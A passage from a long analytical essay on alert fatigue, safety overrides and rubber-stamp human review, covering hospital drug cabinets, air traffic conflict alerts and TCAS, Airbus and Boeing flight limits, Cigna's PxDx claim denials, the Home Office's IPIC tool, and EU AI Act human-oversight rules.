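A delay at the medicine cabinet affects a nurse immediately, because a patient is waiting and other work is piling up. She usually can't see the benefit of waiting for the check, because the benefit is an error that doesn't happen. When she overrides the check, the drug is nearly always the right one, so she learns that overriding is quick and safe.

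The barcode study gives a rough idea of how rarely a nurse would learn from experience that skipping checks is dangerous. Alerts led nurses to change what they were doing nearly four times per 1,000 checks. At that rate, a nurse who skipped 250 checks would miss about one mismatch on average, and it might not harm anyone. Skipping the other 249 would only have saved her time. The checks that nurses skip may be riskier or safer than the ones they make, but one nurse would have to skip a great many to notice the danger.

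The more often people use an emergency override, the less reliably it indicates an emergency. If nurses need it to get a bag of fluids, a red box saying that overrides are for urgent orders is usually irrelevant, and they learn to ignore it. Frequent overrides also make it harder for a supervisor checking the records to spot a dangerous one. If Vaught's figure is right, the override that led to Murphey's death was hard to distinguish from the many others made for the same patient that week.

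Easy overrides also weaken one of Saltzer and Schroeder's arguments for blocking by default, that people soon notice a wrong refusal. A nurse who is wrongly refused a drug notices, but because she can get it anyway, she has less reason to insist that someone repair the cabinet. Likewise, a coding agent's user who writes a broad allow rule to stop needless prompts leaves their cause in place. Ignorance of the faults is only part of the problem, since Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees regularly discussed barcode workarounds and that manufacturers knew about many of them. Repairs are easy to postpone when nurses put up with the extra trouble and the work still gets done.

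Punishing the nurse changes none of this. It could deter some overrides, which are deliberate, but if the cabinets are slow, patients will wait longer for their drugs. It is much less likely to prevent a nurse from misreading a vial, because she believes she has the right one. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, argues that criminal charges lead people to hide errors. Vaught told the doctors about her mistake that same afternoon, and prosecutors later used her admissions against her, so another nurse might well say less. But this case can't show whether nurses now report fewer errors.

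About two years after Murphey's death, ISMP documented a similar mistake. Another nurse used an override, searched with the first few letters of a name and took verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Versed. The patient survived. Tennessee had charged Vaught by then, but this cabinet still accepted a short search.

### Making overrides narrower

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list in March 2018. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because it judged that delaying the drug in an emergency would be more dangerous than keeping it available. The Philadelphia trial suggests that this was a serious concern, since a block on drug orders there delayed or prevented treatment for four patients.

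After the federal inspection in November 2018, the hospital renamed the paralysing drugs it had kept so that each entry began with "PARALYZING AGENT", and nurses could find them on the override screen only by typing "PARA". This was a better safeguard because nurses could still get a paralysing drug in seconds but were unlikely to type "PARA" when looking for a sedative. The hospital also revised its policies, retrained staff and began weekly reviews of patients' charts.

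*Analysis of an Academic Medical Center's Corrective Action Plan* (Stolte, Siwy and colleagues, 2024) rated 76% of these measures as low-leverage, 16% as medium and 8% as high on ISMP's scale of effectiveness. It criticised the hospital for relying too heavily on people acting correctly instead of changing the system. The criticism seems fair, but the percentages count a training course the same as the new search rule, which may have done more good than all the courses together.

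ISMP has recommended since 2019 that nurses type at least five letters when searching for a drug. Versed shares its first two letters with vecuronium and its first three with verapamil, so a five-letter search would have prevented both mix-ups. The two main cabinet makers have added the feature, but hospitals must opt in, according to *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* in Becker's Hospital Review. Typing three more letters adds only about a second to a nurse's search.

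For the most dangerous drugs available by override, ECRI's *Call to action* recommends that the nurse also select a reason for using the drug. A nurse who wants to calm a patient before a scan should find no suitable reason listed under vecuronium. This step could work well if it stays rare, but if hospitals required a reason for every override, nurses might start picking the first one listed, as doctors in Alabama did with allergy alerts.

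ISMP also advises hospitals to limit which drugs nurses can take by override, require an order before they take one, and monitor whether each override was appropriate. It warns that many clinicians see overriding as routine, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *ISMP releases updated medication safety best practices for hospitals*. But Said, Joosub and colleagues' study of a Saudi hospital, *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, notes that no national standard exists for an acceptable override rate. Even a low rate wouldn't be enough if nurses achieved it by making patients wait.

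## Cockpit and control-tower alerts

Aviation uses both alerts and flight limits to guard against dangerous actions. An alert warns a pilot or controller of a danger, but nothing changes until that person acts. A flight limit is built into the controls. On some aircraft, for example, the computers prevent the plane from banking past a certain angle, however far the pilot pushes the stick.

Unlike an alert, a limit works even when nobody is paying attention. But a limit that acts on faulty data can overrule a pilot who is flying correctly, whereas a false alert usually takes only a few seconds of attention. Hospitals face much the same choice between drug alerts and hard stops on prescribing.

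### The conflict alert at Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was coming in to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, when it collided with an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy gave Congress the full analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which she chairs and which investigates American air accidents. The analysis describes the tower's conflict alert, which uses radar data to detect aircraft that may be getting too close. It runs three algorithms at once, some of which predict where the aircraft are going while others use only their current positions. If any of them detects a conflict, an alarm sounds, the letters "CA" flash on the radar display, and the aircraft involved appear in red on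 a list. The alert is the same whichever algorithm triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters that evening. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller agreed, which made the helicopter's pilots responsible for staying clear of the jet.

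The conflict alert came on about 26 seconds before the collision. The controller finished an exchange with another helicopter and, about six seconds after the alert began, asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again said they had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

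Under the rules, a controller who sees two aircraft dangerously close should issue a safety alert, which gives the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, tells the pilot what to do "immediately". The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have prevented the collision. It suggested that the controller asked a question instead because that took less thought. He was handling up to 12 aircraft, and he and the pilots made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes.

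### Was the controller used to the alerts?

Alerts were common at Reagan National. In the 30 minutes before the collision, a conflict alert is audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. The actual number of alerts may have been different, because a long one could run through several transmissions and the recording would miss any that began and ended between them. Controllers told investigators that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the problem.

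In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) told the NTSB's January meeting that alerts were common at the airport, that they appeared the same whatever their severity, and that desensitization was "a concern". She didn't call it a cause, which seems right, because the controller responded within about six seconds and remembered noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic himself. His assistant heard the alert too. The tower supervisor didn't remember it, but the NTSB attributes his poor vigilance to complacency and more than two hours in the position without a break.

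The controller noticed the alert, but his response was too weak. Perhaps he had learned from earlier alerts that a quick check was usually enough. A different sound for the most urgent conflicts might have prompted him to give an instruction instead of asking a question, although the crew had also told him they could see the jet, which gave him a more specific reason for confidence.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had known about the problem for years. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, it commissioned a study of 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at 22 facilities. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers often took no action in response to the alerts. En route centres in the table below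 handle aircraft flying between airports, and terminal facilities handle aircraft near airports.

| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en route centres | 62% | 91% |
| No response, terminal facilities | 44% | 61% |
| Estimated share of nuisance alerts | 81–87% | 87–97% |

None of the alerts that controllers didn't respond to involved an operational error, the FAA's term for aircraft getting closer than the rules allow. Most nuisance alerts were technically correct but not useful to controllers. When controllers acted, they did so before the alert 67% of the time, and about a third of conflict alerts were so short that the problem must already have been resolving. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended making alerts more obvious as a conflict becomes more urgent and adding a "snooze" function that would bring back a silenced alert if the situation changed.

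More than 18 years later, the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* again recommends that the FAA vary conflict alerts by severity and train controllers to use the new version. An FAA manager testified that software improvements could already give each of the three algorithms its own colour or sound. That would help, though which algorithm triggers an alert is only a rough guide to its urgency. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of conflict alerts in West African airspace, warns that controllers may come to disregard alerts if frequent false ones sound the same as alarms from other systems.

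### An exception that became the normal procedure

The conflict alert was a small part of what went wrong. The NTSB lists the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path first among the causes, along with its failure to review the route and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude over the river's eastern shore would have had only about 75 feet of vertical clearance from a jet approaching that runway. The helicopter was also flying too high, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet low. The limitations of the alerts on both aircraft also contributed.

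Visual separation resembles the overrides at Vanderbilt's medicine cabinets more than the conflict alert does. Without it, the rules required a helicopter and an airliner to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. This worked like default-deny, because the aircraft couldn't come closer unless a pilot reported seeing the other one and the controller approved. Enforcing the distances all the time would have meant holding helicopters back and sending some airliners around for another approach. Controllers therefore offered visual separation as early as they could, and helicopter crews learned to ask for it.

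Pilots and controllers then began to skip the check that justified the exception. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it. In November 2024, FAA inspectors noticed a few occasions when a controller told airliners that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had reported it. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot answered almost immediately, while the jet was one of several points of light near the horizon. The NTSB thinks that his reply was probably automatic and that he picked out the wrong aircraft.

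From January 2018 to February 2025, helicopters on two of the area's routes came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times. None of these encounters ended in a collision before January 2025, which gave everyone reason to trust the arrangement. But unlike a nurse's skipped barcode scan, the encounters left radar records that could have shown the FAA how little margin remained.

### Warnings that designers or managers switched off

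The jet also had its own collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. TCAS gives a traffic advisory when another aircraft is close, so the crew can look for it. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed.

The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS did not go on to issue a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to manoeuvre, because it suppresses these below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers chose that height partly to avoid needless instructions near airports, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other. Homendy reports that the crew would probably have followed an instruction, which might have prevented the collision. The NTSB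 has asked the FAA to study whether a newer system could give instructions at lower heights. A study is a reasonable first step, since a needless instruction could endanger an aircraft that is about to land.

The FAA had restricted alerts much more crudely on Guam before Korean Air Flight 801 crashed there on August 6, 1997. The Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which compares an aircraft's height with the terrain and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. Because the system had produced too many needless warnings, the FAA had set it to ignore everything within 54 nautical miles, so it worked only in the outermost mile of its 55-mile range.

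In its 2000 report, the NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the captain's badly flown approach and the other pilots' failure to challenge him. It also listed the FAA's restriction as a contributing factor, because a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, in time to warn the crew. FAA inspectors had noted the restriction in 1995, but nobody had removed it.

Guam's warning was silent because someone had earlier switched off almost the whole system to stop nuisance alerts. Alert fatigue on the night played no part, since no alert appeared for the controller to miss. Such a broad restriction is hard to defend. If a few hills or approach paths caused most of the false alarms, the FAA could have excluded those and kept the warning everywhere else. A developer who tires of prompts for one test script and allows every Python program makes the same mistake.

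The crash of Northwest Flight 255 in Detroit on August 16, 1987, is less well supported than Guam as an example of people disabling a nuisance alarm, though the two are often cited together. The crew missed a checklist and tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. A take-off warning should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but the cockpit recording contains none.

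Investigators found that the warning system had no electrical power and traced the interruption to a circuit breaker. They couldn't determine whether someone had pulled the breaker, or whether it had tripped or failed to pass current while closed. In many retellings, the crew pulled it to silence false warnings while taxiing. That is possible, since adding engine power on the ground could set off the warning, but the NTSB didn't establish it.

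The better-supported lesson from Detroit is that the crew could not tell a failed warning system from a safe take-off, because both were silent. The NTSB recommended changes so that a failure light would come on if the system lost power. Guam's controllers had a similar problem, because a display with no alerts could mean either that every aircraft was high enough or that the software was not checking them.

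### Controllers who kept responding to true alerts

But frequent false alerts don't always teach people to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how quickly, and whether the aircraft got closer to each other than the rules allow.

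Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at facilities with more false alerts missed true alerts or responded to them late more often, or that aircraft there got too close more often. The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that controllers inevitably start ignoring a system when nearly half its alerts are false.

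One possible reason is that slightly more than half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than for most prompts or drug alerts. In an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowed down when only 25% were. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the FAA estimate that more than 80% of conflict alerts are a nuisance, but that estimate includes correct alerts about problems the controller has already handled. Those alerts are useless, but unlike false ones, they may still confirm that the software works.

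Controllers can also check an alert against the radar display. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews Getty's experiment, among others, and reports four new ones on the effect of such checks. In total, 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while working on other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, depending on the group.

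When half or fewer of the alarms were correct and participants could not check them, most participants left many alarms unanswered. Giving them access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took more effort, but the benefit depended on how much other work they had. This may help explain why a controller can handle unreliable alerts well on an ordinary shift but respond poorly with 12 aircraft on the radio. A coding agent's user who sees only `python3 setup.py` in a prompt has no equivalent of the radar display to check it against.

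The air traffic control results may also reflect skill largely unrelated to alerts. Wickens and colleagues, like Allendoerfer and colleagues, found that controllers often acted before the alert. If a controller has already turned one of the aircraft, ignoring the alert makes no practical difference. This makes the Wickens study weaker evidence that people keep trusting unreliable alerts, and better evidence that they can stay safe if they monitor the situation themselves.

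*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that student pilots in a laboratory complied with a traffic alert less often as it became more prone to false alarms. Their performance on a task resembling flying improved, because ignoring the alert freed their attention for it.

*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) argues that a high false alarm rate does harm when, combined with pilots' goals, it leads them to behave in ways that make the whole system less safe, but that it isn't necessarily bad in itself. This fits both sets of results. If the argument is right, designers need to measure what people do after an alert as well as how often the alert is wrong.

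### Do pilots follow collision-avoidance instructions?

Resolution advisories leave pilots much less discretion than a conflict alert leaves a controller. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after TCAS instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but so did the second, because a controller had told them to. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that it had been unclear which instruction took precedence. Investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots should now respond to the first instruction within five seconds.

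Many pilots don't appear to follow the advisories. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measured compliance using a year of radar data from the continent's busiest airspace. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reports that pilots followed only 38%, and that in 58% of cases they didn't follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, gives the share flown the opposite way as 34%.

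The eight-second test can fail a pilot who does everything right, though. A pilot in level flight who is told to descend has five seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds at the expected acceleration to reach the required speed. That takes 8.1 seconds in total, so the aircraft would narrowly fail. If the pilot was already descending at that speed and was told to climb, the aircraft would need the 3.1 seconds just to level off, so it could still be descending when the researchers took their measurement.

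The researchers therefore measured again at 12 seconds. Measured compliance was much higher, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The researchers also devised a second method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has now added this method to its flight-data platform so that airlines can compare their pilots' responses more fairly, according to its *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025*.

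Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to correctly follow instructions to climb or descend, however long the instructions lasted, so slow aircraft can't account for every failure. Airline crews did better than cargo, military and business crews, but the type of aircraft made no significant difference. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft. But FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL acknowledged the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses made flying less safe.

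Alert fatigue seems an unlikely main cause. The researchers recorded 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years, too rarely for most pilots to get used to them. Pilots are more likely to be startled or out of practice, or to believe they can see the other aircraft and avoid it themselves. EUROCONTROL didn't study the reasons, so these are guesses. If they are right, making alerts rare prevents habituation but leaves people unprepared to respond.

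Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found a training programme effective. Their pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average but complied fully in only 68% of test runs, so how well they appear to perform depends on the measure. When the aircraft flew the manoeuvre automatically, full compliance rose overall but fell sharply for instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow the instructions and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

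Some crews also fly with the instructions turned off. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day used a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Crews can have legitimate reasons for this, such as a technical fault. But in a simulator study described in *Understanding Realistic Attacks*, crews who believed the system was malfunctioning tended to choose the same mode or put TCAS on standby. Crews who distrust the system can therefore miss correct instructions for the rest of the flight.

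### Hard limits at Airbus and soft limits at Boeing

A flight limit can work without anyone obeying an alert. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees and limit how hard it can pull up. They also prevent it from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

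Boeing's 777, which followed in 1995, also has computers that detect a steep bank or an approaching stall, but they respond by making the controls heavier. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, and the pilot has to use more force to bank further. Pilots can therefore override the Boeing limit, unlike the Airbus one, but doing so takes continuous effort and is unlikely to happen by accident.

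The argument for Airbus's hard limits is that a frightened pilot can demand the aircraft's full performance without having to judge how far is safe. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the captain landed it on the Hudson River and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the limits let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But hard limits also reduce the pilot's control, and just before touchdown they kept the nose from rising as far as he commanded.

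Boeing gives pilots the last word on the grounds that designers can't foresee every emergency. Supporters of this approach often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus limit would normally allow. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. However, nobody can know whether a gentler recovery would have failed, and an aircraft with hard limits might never have entered the dive.

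Faulty data is a more serious objection to hard limits. In October 2008, a unit on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent the flight computers false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pushed its nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The crew couldn't overpower the computers just by pulling harder. This was the equivalent of a false alarm for a system that blocks actions, and it harmed the people on board immediately.

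Airbus designed the system to drop some of the limits when its computers detect unreliable data, so pilots can then exceed them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the computers turned off the stall protection. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood they had stalled. Pilots who have flown for years with a dependable limit may struggle to recognise the danger when that limit is gone.

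Giving the pilot the final say doesn't guarantee safety either, if the pilot doesn't know what to override. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. It wasn't a flight limit like the 777's, but crews could disconnect the motor it used. Faulty readings triggered the software repeatedly in 2018 and 2019, and two crews were unable to regain control, leading to crashes that killed 346 people.

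Accident rates can't easily settle which approach is better, because the limits rarely make the difference and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways. Both approaches also depend on measurements, such as bank angle, that an aircraft can take many times a second, and on engineers knowing within a narrow range where flying becomes dangerous. Most approval systems have nothing comparable, since no instrument can measure whether a user wants a folder deleted.

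## Human sign-off on automated insurance and immigration decisions

Deciding whether a blood test was medically necessary, or whether someone on immigration bail should wear a GPS tag, takes judgment. When software proposes such a decision, a law or contract often requires a person to confirm it. The American insurer Cigna and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, both have software that compares records with rules and recommends a decision for a person to act on. These systems are not AI agents, but a person can rubber-stamp their recommendations just as easily as an agent's request to run a shell command.

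Cigna's software recommends denying payment, so a doctor who approves a recommendation denies the patient's claim. A miss here is a denial that a careful doctor would have stopped.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

Many American states require an insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described how Cigna handled these reviews in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna had a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Its software, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), flagged claims that didn't match the list and sent them to company doctors called medical directors. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former employee said,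 "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, or about 3,000 per working day. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved, so the figures don't give a denial rate.

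Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, explained that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at the claim, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay a small bill without question. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so the denials were worthwhile only if reviewers spent little time on them.

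A quick denial can still be correct. Muney said the system stopped payment for unnecessary or even harmful care and identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But Cigna wrongly refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, calling it medically unnecessary even though it had found a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An outside reviewer who read his medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test. This one case doesn't show how many other denials were wrong.

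Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had built the system to pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also said its doctors could not reject claims without examining them. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

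So the two sides disagree about what counts as a review as well as how long it took. A doctor who only checks a diagnosis code against a coverage policy largely repeats what the software has already done. That check might catch a software fault, but it won't reveal whether the patient had a good reason for the test.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that their policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that Cigna let its PxDx algorithm decide. Cigna replied that it had kept to the policies because the patients' own complaint described doctors using the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He ruled that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes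 the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

That ruling decided only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about what the doctors did. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and he removed three of the six plaintiffs for lack of standing. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so Cigna could lose even if most of its denials were medically sound.

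Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses. Both sides proposed that arguments over whether the two plaintiffs could represent a wider class of patients run until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm".

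### Officials who must explain a rejection

The Home Office's software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies "business rules" to immigration records, recommends which action an official might consider next and lists the cases in order of priority. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

After a year of freedom-of-information requests by Privacy International, a campaign group, the Home Office released redacted training materials in October 2024. Privacy International reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must write an explanation if they reject an automated recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

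*Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, includes the government's answer. The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations from IPIC, which only makes recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year. It added that an accepted recommendation takes effect only once staff enter the action in the main casework system.

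The last point is the strongest, because the extra step gives an official another chance to reconsider and makes accepting more work than it first appears. The absence of acceptance targets helps less, because an official with a backlog has a reason to save time whether or not anyone counts acceptances.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, which it allowed, and it didn't test how carefully officials reviewed IPIC's recommendations. The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office says IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, while Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens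 stay in Britain.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Officials use the tool in quarterly reviews to decide whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a device that isn't fitted to the body. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) reports that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and that an automatically generated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. If that is right, an official could review every recommendation carefully and still have no say over that minimum time, which is one of the most important parts of the decision.

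Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that officials used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, and that the ICO was investigating the complaint. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) records no ruling and no change to either program.

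### How a few minutes of typing can tilt decisions

Asking officials to explain only the recommendations they reject gives them an incentive not to override the software. The Home Office could have created this incentive without anyone wanting officials to accept bad recommendations. A team that maintains software has a good reason to ask why people reject its suggestions, because the answers show which rules need fixing, while an acceptance seems to need no explanation.

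The effect is largest in doubtful cases. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let *a* be the harm, as the official sees it, of accepting a wrong recommendation, *r* the harm of rejecting a right one, and *c* the burden of writing an explanation, all in the same units. Accepting has an expected cost of *pa*, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*r* + *c*. The official does better by rejecting only when

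*p* > (*r* + *c*) / (*a* + *r*).

If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one are equally bad, say 10 units each, and no explanation is needed, the official should reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting requires an explanation, and writing it is a burden of 3 units, the threshold for rejecting rises from 50% to 65%. The official now accepts every recommendation with a 50–65% chance of being wrong, and each of those decisions looks reasonable to the official. A backlog makes this worse because writing explanations leaves less time for other cases.

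These numbers are invented, and real officials don't calculate like this. Privacy International's summary of its complaint gives no acceptance rates, so the tilt towards acceptance is inferred from the software's design, and nobody has shown how large it is. Having to give a reason may have little effect on someone who badly wants to reject a recommendation, as with the Alabama doctors who had to give one when they overrode allergy alerts. But those doctors had chosen the drug and wanted the patient to have it. An immigration official has no such stake in rejecting a recommendation, and the person who would benefit from the rejection isn't present.

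At Cigna, the difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing seems to have been far greater. A doctor who agreed with PxDx could sign fifty denials at once, while one who doubted a denial would presumably have had to take it out of the batch and look at the file.

The Home Office could ask officials for a short reason when they accept a recommendation as well as when they reject one, although reasons for accepting would probably soon become boilerplate. It might do better to stop requiring reasons for most rejections and ask a sample of officials about both kinds of decision. That would still show which rules need fixing. Giving officials equal time to change either decision looks like an easy improvement.

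### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The high-risk category includes many systems for migration, public benefits, hiring and policing. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. Under the Act, they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Article 26 requires the organisation using the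 system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements are sensible, and the duty to provide authority and support addresses problems that a better screen can't fix. The duty about automation bias looks weaker. An organisation could meet much of it with a training course, but training may not make anyone more careful, as the survey by Wu and colleagues suggested for coding agents. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad recommendations the overseers catch.

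One use, identifying people from biometric data at a distance, requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27 that year, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The new date for the listed high-risk uses, such as migration, is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

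Article 14 wouldn't cover Cigna's American plans or the Home Office. It might not cover a European copy of either system, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", and ProPublica describes PxDx as a list that Cigna's staff drew up.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that the policies fail because people can't provide the oversight they require. In experiments, people struggled to tell which of an algorithm's predictions were right, and they followed some wrong ones and overrode some right ones.

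Green also argues that an oversight rule can do harm even if it looks like just an extra precaution. An agency that wants to adopt a doubtful algorithm can point to the person who will check it. The promise of review makes the system acceptable to the public without making it more accurate, and when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who signed. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have a say before the agency could go ahead.

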